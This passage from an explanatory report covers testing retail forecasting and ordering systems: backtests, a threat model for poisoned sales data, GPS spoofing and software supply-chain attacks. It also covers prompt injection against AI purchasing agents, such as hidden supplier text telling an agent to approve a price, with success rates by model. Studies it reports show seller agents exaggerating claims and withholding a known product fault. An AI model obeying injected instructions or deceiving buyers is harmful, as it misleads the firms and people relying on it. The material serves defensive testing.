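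It is less clear how much accuracy and cost diverge in practice. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues, 2026) simulated demand for lorry parts and fed forecasts from seven methods into the same ordering policy. XGBoost, a tree-based model like LightGBM, had a mean absolute error 17% lower than Croston's method, a simple technique that forecasts the size of sales and the gaps between them separately. But XGBoost's stock costs were 11% higher. Random Forest was as accurate as XGBoost, but its stock costs were only about 1% higher than those of Croston's method. In *Beyond Accuracy*, which used real sales of food products, the model with the lowest root-mean-square error (which penalises large misses more heavily) had costs less than 1% above the lowest. Accuracy therefore seems good enough to eliminate bad models, but a firm choosing between closely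 matched models should compare their costs.

### Two older cases: Nike and Target Canada

In February 2001, Nike said that new planning software had led it to order too many of some shoes and too few of others, costing it about $100 million in sales that quarter. The vendor, i2 Technologies, responded that it advised customers to limit customisation and introduce the software in stages.

Target opened its first Canadian stores in 2013 and announced its withdrawal from Canada in January 2015. Press accounts later described product records full of mistakes, such as dimensions in the wrong units, and distribution centres that overflowed while store shelves were empty. The forecasting software also had little Canadian sales history to use.

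Nike's trouble came from conventional planning software and the way the company introduced it, and much of Target's came from data that people had entered in a hurry, so neither was a failure of modern machine learning. A better forecasting model at Target would have relied on the same bad records.

### Backtesting on successive past periods

A backtest runs a model on past data while withholding everything that came later. For the grocery store, the tester starts at 1 March of last year, gives the model only the data available that evening and lets it place an order. The tester then applies the next day's sales, updates the stock and repeats the process for a year. It is best to change one thing at a time. *FAME* (2026) describes a replay that replaced only the demand forecast and kept the order-up-to policy and capacity limits fixed, so that any difference in shortages came from the forecast.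 If an ordering agent places the orders, the tester also has to repeat each run, because the agent's decisions can vary even when demand is identical.

Backtests can easily include information that wasn't available at the time of the forecast. Common examples are stock records corrected afterwards, promotions changed at the last minute, and actual weather used in place of that morning's weather forecast. Tuning can also leak information if the firm chooses a model's settings on the same weeks it uses for the final score. Szabłowski held out the last 18 weeks of data for the final test and chose settings on the most recent tenth of the rest.

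At a service level of 95%, the store should run short in about 4 of the 73 separate five-day intervals in a year. A forecast that is 5% too low would produce about 10 shortages, and one that is 10% too low would produce about 22, so a year is long enough to detect the 10% bias even for a single product.

Backtests can overstate a model's accuracy in two ways. They usually treat recorded sales as demand, so a model that has learned from sales limited by hidden shortages will look sound. Pretrained models may also have already seen the test data in training. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the training of 22 such models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of them. In documented cases, overlap between training and test data had improved scores by more than 50%. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*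 (2025) notes that TimesFM and Chronos trained on M4, a well-known set of competition data, so their scores on it don't show how well they forecast unseen data.

Testing on a retailer's unpublished sales avoids direct overlap with the model's training data, but the model may still have learned about the same period from other series. Only data from after the model was trained are fully safe. Buyers should also be wary of results selected by a vendor, since Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which 46% of the models could be made to look like the best available by choosing just four test sets.

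### Replaying shocks and corrupting inputs

An average year may contain no crisis, so the tester adds one. The replay can include the spring of 2020, a heatwave or the week a competitor opened, and the tester can also artificially multiply demand or lengthen the delivery time.

Suppose demand jumps from 100 to 150 units a day just after the store has placed its order. Customers will want 250 more units than expected over the protection interval, but the store has only 74 units of safety stock. It will probably run out on the second day whichever model it uses. The test should therefore measure how quickly each model recovers and how much it over-orders once the surge ends. A model that still forecasts 150 after demand has returned to 100 sets the target 250 units too high, which is two and a half days of sales. Replaying one shock can't show how the model would handle a different one.

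To test for bad data, the tester corrupts one input at a time. For example, if the till feed omits a day's sales of 100 units, the stock record stays at 270 when the true figure is 170. A forecast based on the average of the last seven days also falls, from 100 to about 86, which lowers the target to about 502. The recorded total of stock on hand and on order is 570, so the store orders nothing when it should have ordered 104. A well-designed system would flag that a product that sells 100 units a day had apparently sold none, and hold the calculation until someone had checked the feed.

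A separate test should add random errors to the stock record, similar in size to the gaps the firm found when it counted its shelves. If the record is 30 units too high, the effective target falls to 544 and the service level to about 84%. These tests cover only the corruptions that testers anticipated, and faults that are harmless alone can cause problems in combination.

### Scoring by cost and against a simple rule

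The results of all these replays should be in money as well as units:

cost = lost sales × cost per missing unit + leftover stock × cost per leftover unit

An average over all products can hide serious failures. If 200 of the chain's 20,000 products have forecasts that are 10% too low, the average service level falls only from 95% to 94.75%. The tester should report the worst weeks and the worst products separately, and compare the largest loss from any single event with the tolerable loss the firm set beforehand.

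Different models also fail on different products. Iyer and Dabbeeru found that LightGBM did best on fast sellers and heavily promoted products, while a model that tracks a changing state for each product did best on products with short histories. Averaging the two forecasts gave the lowest error in 22 of 27 comparisons. Iyer and Dabbeeru advise retailers to rerun every comparison on their own data, including those in which a model did worse.

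A cost score is only reliable if the costs assigned to leftover stock and shortages are realistic. The VN2 rules assumed that leftover goods never spoil, so a model that ordered far too much fresh fish could still score well under the same costs. Few firms know how much they lose when a shortage sends a customer to another supermarket, so it helps to repeat the calculation with a higher and a lower figure.

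Firms should also test every model against a rule that a buyer could calculate on paper, such as the average of the last four sales figures for the same weekday. *Forecasting*, a review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), describes simple methods such as exponential smoothing, which gives more weight to recent data, as robust and less likely than complex models to mistake noise for a pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the best model's stock costs were 18.7% lower than those of a naive forecast. If a new model saves much less than that, the firm may reasonably decide it isn't worth the extra work to maintain and check. Beating the simple rule doesn't prove that a model is good, however, because both may rely on the same false stock record.

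### Running in parallel before release

In a parallel run, the new model receives live data and calculates an order every evening, but the store continues to send the old system's orders. Staff compare the two and investigate large differences. The run tests the model on the real feeds, with their delays and gaps, and tests a pretrained model on data that can't have been part of its training. TechTarget argues that many older processes worked because staff quietly compensated for gaps in them, so the comparison should include the old system's orders both before and after buyers edited them, to show how much that system depends on people.

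A one-week test run is too short, because a steady bias of 10 units a day takes about 16 days to stand out from the random variation in this product's demand. The run should also include at least one promotion and one public holiday. Even an eight-week run in spring would show little about how the model performs at Christmas.

A parallel run is limited mainly because the new model's orders never reach the depot. If the model orders too little, no shelf empties and no shortage enters its next round of training data, so the run can't reveal the spiral from 90 units to 86 and then 83. It also can't show how the depot would respond. To test for these effects, the firm has to let the model's orders take effect, first in a few stores that it compares with similar stores still using the old system. Staff in the trial stores should count the stock at the start and the end, since errors in the records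 may otherwise make the new model look better or worse than it is.

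## Testing for deliberate manipulation of data and messages

Backtests and trial stores show how a model performs when errors in its data are accidental. An attacker chooses the product, the week and the size of the error, so averages based on past accidents no longer apply. If the till feed fails by accident once every five years, the firm can spread the loss over five years. An attacker who can alter the feed can do so every week, or wait for the busy week before Christmas.

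### Who would attack, and what they know

A threat model sets out who would gain from a wrong decision, what they could alter and how much they know about the system. For the grocery chain, it might look like this:

| Attacker | Possible gain | What they could alter | What they would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Hiding theft or favouring a supplier | Sales and stock records | Often the ordering rule and the alarms |
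| Rival | Empty shelves at the chain's stores | Online orders, by placing and cancelling them | Prices and what is on the shelf |
| Supplier | Larger orders or higher prices | Quotes, delivery notices, product data | The chain's past orders |
| Extortionist or thief | A ransom or stolen goods | Whatever a stolen password opens; a lorry's position signal | Varies |
| State | Military advantage or disruption | Satellite signals across a region | Possibly nothing about the chain |

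The last column matters because many published attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's internal numbers (a white-box attack), but an attacker can do damage with less knowledge. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) attacked forecasts of electricity demand by changing only the temperatures that the forecaster obtained from an online weather service. Their attacker knew the type of model but none of its internal numbers. One method was to train a substitute model on similar data and look for changes that fooled it. The other was to send the real model slightly different inputs and watch how its forecasts moved. Changing the temperatures by a few degrees pushed the forecasts up or down, which in simulations raised operating costs and could force the grid to cut off customers.

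The grocery chain's forecasts also use weather data bought from an outside provider, so its threat model should include that provider. Suppliers can learn about the ordering rule without any special access by watching how the chain's orders change after a promotion or a late delivery.

Attackers can manipulate sales and sensor data, position signals, and messages to purchasing agents, and each of these routes deserves its own tests. Tampered model files need different checks, on purchased software, and attacks on refrigeration controls need checks on physical equipment.

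### Poisoning sales data without setting off the alarm

False sales figures poison a model if it learns from them during initial training or a later update. If they only distort a trained model's forecast, researchers call the attack evasion. Correcting the input is enough to recover from evasion, but a poisoned model also needs retraining on clean data.

In *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, Naveiro (2021) tested whether an attacker could poison a supermarket's forecasts without being noticed. The supermarket forecast daily sales of one product using a model based on the recent trend and weekly pattern, which it updated with each day's sales. On day 70, it had to decide how much to stock for a three-day weekend starting on day 75. With the true sales figures, the most profitable stock was 136 units.

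The supermarket also had a statistical alarm. Each day, the alarm divided the probability that the forecasting model had given to that day's sales by the probability that an alternative model had given to them. A low ratio, *H*, means that the alternative explained the day better. To catch small discrepancies that persist, the alarm multiplied the ratios of consecutive days:

*V* today = *H* today × min(1, *V* yesterday)

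It went off when *V* fell below a threshold. If *V* started at 1, three days in a row with a ratio of 0.5 would bring it down to 0.125.

The attacker could falsify sales for the three weeks before day 70 and wanted the supermarket to stock no more than 116 units. A computer search found false figures that achieved this while keeping the lowest value of *V* as high as possible. These figures reduced weekend sales gradually over three successive weekends. The model adapted to the apparent decline, the best stock level fell to 116, and *V* stayed close to its normal values, so the alarm did not go off.

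Naveiro then looked for the false figures that differed least from the true ones. These also reduced stock to 116, but they would have triggered the alarm. A firm that tests its alarm only with small random changes or only with large sudden ones would miss the gradual attack.

Naveiro describes the goal as a cut of at least 20%, but the drop from 136 to 116 units is about 15%. A 20% cut would have meant stocking 108 units or fewer. The experiment also covered only one product, and its attacker knew the model, the profit calculation, the alarm and the true sales for all three weeks before choosing any false figures. That is unrealistic, because few insiders would know that much and nobody knows future sales.

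An attacker needs much less knowledge just to change the data gradually. Suppose someone takes half a unit off the grocery store's reported sales on the first day, one unit on the second, and so on for 20 days, until the reports are 10 units too low. A forecast that averages the last seven days lags behind the reports by about four days, so during the decline it is only about two units above them. A steady error of two units would take around 400 days to stand out from the random variation in daily sales. Meanwhile, the forecast sinks towards 90 and the service level towards 70%. Measuring forecast error doesn't help, because the forecast and the sales it is compared with both come from the falsified reports.

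Physical stock is harder to fake than sales data. If the altered sales also update the stock record, the record will be 105 units too high after 20 days, because it still includes goods that customers have taken. The excess reduces the store's orders even further, but one shelf count would reveal it. Theft leaves the same gap, so the count alone would not identify the cause. If the attacker alters only the forecasting model's copy of the sales data, comparing that copy with the till's total would expose the difference on the first day.

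### When a bad forecast does little damage

A manipulated forecast costs money only if it changes a decision. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, tested how often this happens in factories that move production to the hours when electricity is cheapest. They trained a neural network to forecast hourly German electricity prices from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. A scheduling program used the price forecasts to plan each day's production. The simulated attacker knew the network's parameters and altered its inputs.

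One attack was designed to maximize the error in the price forecast. The other, which Kortmann and Cramer call the mirror attack, was designed to invert the day's price pattern so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large, but the mirror attack cost the factories more.

Adding the same amount to every price doesn't change which hours are cheapest. If electricity costs €40 at night and €80 at noon, a forecast of €70 and €110 is badly wrong, but the factory still runs at night. With a forecast of €80 and €40, the average is right, but the factory runs at noon, when electricity is more expensive.

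Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person could overlook changes to the inputs of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation. They simulated November 2024 for four processes under the mirror attack:

| Process | Monthly saving without an attack | Lost to a hard-to-notice attack | Lost to an attack five times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
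| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

The hard-to-notice attack left every process with more than 90% of its savings. The stronger attack made the aluminium plant worse off than if it had ignored prices and run at a constant rate. Kortmann and Cramer set the boundary between the two attacks by looking at charts of the altered data, so it is less certain than the euro figures make it seem.

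The factories had to produce the same amount each day, and the forecast affected only the timing. The grocery store's forecast determines how much it orders. Lowering every day's forecast by 10 units would barely affect a factory's schedule, but it would take 50 units off the store's order-up-to level. The depot's allocation is more like the factory's problem. If the depot divides stock in proportion to the stores' forecasts, cutting them all by 10% leaves the split unchanged, while raising one store's forecast takes stock from the others. A tester should therefore measure each attack by the cost of the resulting decision and try several patterns of error, since the pattern that most reduces forecast accuracy may barely harm the firm.

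### False positions from ships and lorries

Models that predict arrival times rely on positions that ships and lorries get from satellite navigation, usually GPS. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver can't determine its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the receiver reports a false position. The two often occur together. Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explained in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* that jamming first cuts a receiver off from the real satellites, and the receiver then locks on to the stronger counterfeit signal while searching for a replacement.

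Ships broadcast their GPS position through the Automatic Identification System, which helps them avoid collisions. Kassas points out in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* that spoofing therefore also sends false positions to shore authorities, insurers and commercial tracking services. A retailer that buys tracking data could receive these false positions even if it has no equipment near the interference.

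Interference is now routine. Windward, a maritime intelligence company, counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day in the third quarter of 2026, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. That was only 0.9% more than the previous quarter, but the number of ships affected rose 11.7% to 124,235.

Some incidents cause serious damage. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia's displays showed it jumping hundreds of miles south in the Red Sea, and it later ran aground. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* put the damage at millions of dollars and the salvage at more than five weeks. Faragher estimated that two groundings and a collision caused by interference in 2025 cost close to $100 million in total.

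GPS interference isn't always an attack, and very little of it is aimed at retailers. Kassas lists military activity, crime and accidental misuse as its sources. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes false position jumps that affected ships approaching Long Beach in January 2026. Official minutes named a GPS test as the likely cause. False positions affect an arrival-time model the same way whatever the motive, so a firm should test for them even if its threat model includes no one who would want to mislead it.

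Suppose a false position makes the store's delivery look two days late, and the replenishment model extends the delivery time from four days to six. The protection interval becomes seven days, the order-up-to level rises to 7 × 100 + 1.645 × 20 × √7 ≈ 787 units, and the next order is about 213 units too large. A false position that hides a real two-day delay leaves the store with far too little stock.

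A speed check catches the crudest errors. If a lorry seems to cover 340 km in ten minutes, a reported position must be false. But if the signal shows the lorry moving at 60 km/h when it is doing 50, every reading looks plausible, and after four hours the position is 40 km out. Detecting this requires another source of information, such as a scan at a depot gate or a call to the driver. According to PortNews, the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency similarly advised mariners in October 2026 to practise fixing their position by radar, sight and the stars.

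### Instructions hidden in supplier messages

An AI purchasing agent receives its operator's instructions and the supplier's message as text, and nothing in the text reliably shows which it should obey. A supplier could hide a line in white type in a quote, telling the agent to treat the price as already approved. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to this confusion over who is giving the instructions.

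*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) measured how often such attacks work on industrial documents. In its procurement task, a model had to extract compliance data from suppliers' quotes and put it into a fixed format. The attackers' text told the model to ignore its instructions, leave something out, change a fact, break the format or leak information. Across the five models, 62.8% of attacks on this task succeeded.

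Attack success rates varied much more by model than by document type. Across all six tasks, attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% against Llama 3.1 8B, 83.8% against Mistral-7B, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against a Claude Sonnet model. (Watson and colleagues call it Claude 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Claude Sonnet 5 in others.) The first three are small models from 2024 or earlier, so a firm using a recent large model should probably expect a rate nearer the bottom of that range.

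Even the Claude model, which never obeyed an instruction to override its task, changed a fact in 45% of the attempts to make it do so. Every such attempt against GPT-4o succeeded. Watson and colleagues suggest that these attacks succeed because a request to correct a fact looks like ordinary work. Attacks hidden in the document, which a supplier is more likely to use, succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for those added to the end of the prompt. The tests used synthetic documents and a model on its own, without the checks a firm might add.

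Newer models aren't always safer. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested attacks that place instructions on web pages. On Amazon pages, 4.44% of them succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 31.67% against its successor, Sonnet 3.7. Success rates also vary by setting. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), customers tried to manipulate firms' service agents for profit. Between 2% and 6% of attempts succeeded in a second-hand marketplace, and the rate was highest in airline support. A vendor's published figure is therefore weak evidence of how the grocery chain's agent would handle the chain's suppliers.

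### Sellers that exaggerate, conceal or answer first

A seller can also mislead a purchasing agent without giving it any instructions. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which buying agents searched for restaurants and contractors, questioned the sellers' agents and paid for an order. Some sellers' descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions. The researchers measured payments to the dishonest seller on a scale with a maximum of 3, so their results aren't success rates:

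| Buying agent's model | Effect of manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Payments usually below 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Usually below 1, but 1.6 under the strongest hidden instructions in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | Hidden instructions often redirected all payments to the dishonest seller |

All the models also favored the first offer they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. In some conditions Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the manipulation best, took the first offer every time. Bansal and colleagues estimate the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. A supplier could exploit this just by replying quickly. The goods were invented and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

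Sellers' agents can also mislead buyers without being told to. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents built on five models sold software tools and rewrote their own product descriptions over many rounds. Their prompt mentioned neither rivals nor honesty. The descriptions came to promise more than the originals had. The exaggeration stayed mild with four of the models, but the gap between claims and evidence differed about tenfold between models.

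The results are worse when the seller has something to hide. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), the sellers' agents knew that the product had a transmission fault, and all the models tested withheld this information when it threatened the sale. A monitor flagged between 83 and 179 deceptions per 100 negotiations. In one example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), where both sides used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 for a kilogram of rice offered it at $1.95 and called that a "fair price".

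Human sellers do all of this too, but the grocery chain's agent may negotiate with hundreds of suppliers at once, with no buyer present to become suspicious. Filtering out hidden instructions won't help against a false delivery date or an invented certificate, because those look like the information the agent is meant to collect.

### What is known about real attacks

It remains unclear whether an attacker has ever deliberately corrupted a forecasting or ordering model in real use. The experiments on forecasts and purchasing agents don't show this, because Naveiro invented the supermarket's attacker, Kortmann and Cramer manipulated a model they had built themselves, and Bansal and colleagues simulated their market. Interference with ships is real, but the accounts of it concern navigation. Kassas mentions a closer case, in which someone used GPS spoofing to help steal $1 million worth of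 tequila from a supply chain on the road, but doesn't say that the false signal fooled a routing or arrival-time model.

A lack of public reports is weak evidence that nothing has happened. A gradual poisoning attack looks like an ordinary forecasting error, and a firm that discovers one has little reason to publicise it. If only one attack in 100 were both discovered and made public, there would be about an 82% chance that none of 20 attacks became public. Academic surveys can also miss attacks that do become public. Chu's search, for example, left out most vendor advisories and reports by security testers.

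The lack of reported attacks makes frequent, large-scale ones less likely, since someone would probably have noticed if attackers were regularly emptying the shelves of large retailers by corrupting their forecasts. Criminals also have simpler ways to make money, such as encrypting a firm's files for ransom. A firm could reasonably rank subtle forecast poisoning below ransomware, but not assign it a probability of zero.

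### A test plan

The firm should run these tests on a copy of the system that can't place real orders or send real messages.

| Target | Test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sales data | Replay last year with sales reduced gradually, then with one sudden drop | Cost, and days until someone notices |
| Weather and other bought-in data | Shift all values in one direction, then change their pattern | Change in the cost of orders |
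| Positions | Freeze a lorry's position, make it jump, and let it drift slowly | Error in the arrival time and in the next order |
| Supplier messages | Put instructions and false facts in emails, quotes and attachments | Share of attempts that change an order, price or payment |
| Competing quotes | Submit the same quotes in a different order | Share of runs in which the agent picks a different supplier |

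Starting with an attacker who knows everything saves work. If even that attacker can't cost the firm more than its tolerable loss, which was £50,000 per event in the worked example, the tester can skip weaker ones. If the loss exceeds the limit, the tester removes one piece of knowledge or access at a time to see which matters most and therefore what to protect. For example, if an attack works only when the attacker knows the alarm threshold, the firm has a good reason to restrict who can see it.

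Tests on messages need many attempts. If all of 100 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, a supplier who sent 50 such messages would have a 78% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. For agents that keep notes between sessions, the tester should also plant a false statement and check purchases several weeks later. Chu found no benchmark that covers such attacks. The firm should also repeat the message tests after every model update, given the jump between the two Sonnet versions.

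Independent data sources are the main defence against altered records. The grocery chain can compare reported sales with card payments, and with deliveries minus the change in counted stock. It can also check a supplier's certificate with the body that issued it. The sources must draw on separate original data, and no one person should be able to alter both. Two tracking services that rely on ships' broadcasts will both show a false position if a ship broadcasts one, and an insider with access to both the till records and the stock system can change them to match.

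**Signed data** let the recipient detect changes made in transit. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the recipient's check of that code fails if anyone has changed the message. The message also needs a date or serial number, or an attacker could send yesterday's genuine sales file again. Bansal and colleagues mention a Google protocol that uses signed "mandates" for payments by agents. However, a signature shows only who sent the data and that nobody has altered them since, so a dishonest supplier can still sign a false delivery date, and a tampered till can still sign false sales.

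**Separating the reading of messages from the authority to buy** limits what a successful injection can do. One model reads the supplier's message and fills in a few fields, such as product, quantity, price and delivery date, but has no access to the ordering or payment systems. An ordinary program then compares the fields with the contract and the list of approved suppliers, and only that program can pass an order on. If a hidden instruction tells the model to approve a price of £2.40 when the contract price is £2.00, the program still rejects the order.

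The program has to enforce the format itself. Watson and colleagues' instructions to the models prohibited extra fields, but in every task at least 61% of attacks on the format still succeeded. A false value in a permitted field, such as a delivery date the supplier doesn't intend to meet, can also get through if it falls within the contract. Order caps limit the damage from such values, and the supplier's delivery record shows how reliable its dates are.

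The bias towards early offers is easier to correct. The firm can hold all quotes until a deadline and then give them to the agent together, in random order. If the agent's choice still depends on the order of the quotes, a program can rank them by price and delivery date instead.

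## Checking models and software bought from others

A retailer that buys a planning system gets a model, which is a file of numbers set during training, and libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that load the model and connect it to sales data from the tills. The training data rarely come with the model, but they affect every forecast it makes. If the vendor hosts the service, the model and libraries run on the vendor's computers and the retailer sees only the forecasts. The price usually includes updates, so the system that the retailer tested in March may not be the one that calculates its orders in June. The same is true for a carrier that buys route-planning software.

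Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured how much software an AI system can depend on. They chose 48 open-source projects that primary sources confirmed were used in production, covering every role from collecting data to running a finished model. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, which are packages they need to work. Tracing those packages' own dependencies led to 11,508 packages. The total came to about 392 million lines of code, with almost four lines in the indirect packages for every line in the chosen projects. A forecasting vendor would probably need fewer packages, but the count leaves out the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++.

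### Four obstacles to checking AI software

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems lack four properties that buyers of ordinary software can often rely on.

Verifiability means an outsider can confirm that a product is what its maker claims. With ordinary software, the outsider can rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the maker's copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, can be rebuilt identically. Training a model twice produces different weights even with the same data and equipment, so the grocery chain couldn't check its vendor's forecaster by retraining it.

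Versioning lets a firm keep every part of a system at a known version and return to it later. Parts of an AI system depend on one another in undocumented ways. For example, a firm may have set its safety stock to suit one forecasting model's errors, and it would get no warning that a new model makes different errors. Providers can also change a hosted model without telling customers. Cesarano and Monperrus cite tests in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.

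Observability means a firm can notice a change in a system's behaviour and find the part that caused it. If the weather feed, the promotions file and the forecasting model all change in the same fortnight and orders get worse, the firm can't tell which one caused the problem unless it recorded which version of each was used for every order.

Traceability means that a firm can follow a component back to its sources and forward to everything made from it. In December 2023, Stanford researchers identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train several image generators. They recommended withdrawing the models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software tracked which models had been trained on it.

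### Two attacks in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions that collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to a compromised security scanner that the project used to check its software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that PyPI, the public site that distributes Python packages, blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes, and that they were gone by 16:00 UTC.

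Forty minutes was enough to cause serious damage. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reports that Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. An extortion group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, which Mercor did not confirm. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and a class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed. LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its maintainers' credentials, checked earlier versions for tampering and rebuilt its release process.

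The other attack used a fake model on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models and datasets. In May, someone posted a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and copied its documentation almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reported that a script in the repository installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the page showed over 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, although HiddenLayer thought the attackers had almost certainly inflated the figure. Hugging Face removed it, and HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the repository's files to wipe the computer and replace every password stored on it.

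Both attackers wanted credentials and didn't have to alter a model's weights to get them. A buyer should therefore check the code around a model at least as carefully as the model itself.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, with each one's origin, dependencies and any known weaknesses (*TAIBOM*, 2025). The AI version adds models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes extending SPDX, an international standard for such lists, to cover AI.

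These lists are most useful when something goes wrong elsewhere. On the day of the LiteLLM attack, a grocery chain with current lists from all its vendors could have searched them for the library and known within minutes which vendors to call. But a bill of materials is the vendor's own statement, and it doesn't prove that the list is complete or that any component is safe.

AI bills of materials, which list what went into a model, are often incomplete for public models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automatic tool to generate these lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The lists scored an average of 54.3 out of 100 for completeness. Every list had the required fields, such as a serial number, but the section on training data, evaluation and limitations was only 19.5% complete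 on average. About 39% of the lists named a dataset and 73% gave a licence. The tool could use only public information, so a paying customer may be able to get more from a vendor.

The score also counts filled fields without checking whether their contents are true. Since the fake OpenAI repository had copied the real model's documentation, a list generated from it would probably have scored about as well as one for the real model.

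Language-model agents pose a further problem because they choose some of their tools and data while they work. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent that reads a blog post, then downloads and runs a library the post recommends. No list made at delivery could include that library. The grocery chain can reduce the problem by restricting its ordering agent to a fixed set of tools.

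### Origin and signatures

To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. Sigstore, the signing system that *Sentry* (2025) describes, also ties the signature to the signer's identity and records both in a log that buyers can check. A valid signature proves who issued the model and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model forecasts well or that the publisher trained it honestly. An impostor can sign a fake model, so the buyer has to check the signer's name as well as the signature.

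A signature is also reliable only if the publisher's release process is secure. LiteLLM's early evidence suggested that the attackers had bypassed its official process and uploaded their versions directly. If so, checking for an official signature would have exposed the altered versions. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the same attack as a compromise of the release process, which could have given those versions valid signatures.

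Publishers often sign only some of the files in a model package. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that this leaves templates and settings open to changes that the signature check won't detect. Signing the whole package closes the gap, as long as the buyer checks the signature whenever the model runs. That check often depends on someone remembering to do it. For example, NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that enforcing signature checks at download is still manual.

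It is also hard to verify where a compressed model came from. A firm that runs a language model on its own computers often uses a compressed copy, which stores each number less precisely and is usually made by someone other than the original developer. The developer's signature doesn't cover this copy, and a signature from whoever made the copy doesn't prove that it came from the signed original. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies, and none recorded enough about the computing environment for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly.

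Better records could solve much of this problem. After Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings for four of the repositories, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on standard x86 processors. But they also needed the publishers' calibration data, and the method failed for an older release of the compression software.

### File formats and pinned versions

Some model files contain code that runs as soon as a program loads them. Python's pickle format allows this, and Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2024 report of about 100 models on Hugging Face that carried harmful code of this kind. Safer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and their descriptions, so loading the file doesn't run code from it. The numbers may still be unsound, however, and a separate script in the same package can still carry malware, as one did in the fake OpenAI repository.

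Datasets can carry code too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers in July and reached internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models. It closed the loading routes the intruder had used, replaced the affected credentials and advised users to replace theirs. OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it was evaluating at the time.

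Pinning means naming the exact version of each component a system may install, preferably with its hash. This ensures that the system runs the same code the firm tested. The altered LiteLLM versions reached people who had installed the library without specifying a version, sometimes through another package. LiteLLM's official server image pinned its components and was unaffected. The altered versions were available for 40 minutes. An unpinned system that reinstalled its libraries once a day at a random time had about a 3% chance of reinstalling them in that period, and one that did so every half hour was certain to.

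A pinned component keeps its weaknesses until someone updates it. Waiting a few days before accepting routine releases would have avoided the LiteLLM attack, but urgent security fixes can't wait that long. Pinning also works poorly for hosted models, because the provider controls the versions and usually doesn't share the model files. The grocery chain can instead negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to keep each old version running for, say, 90 days after releasing a new one.

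### Acceptance tests and notice of changes

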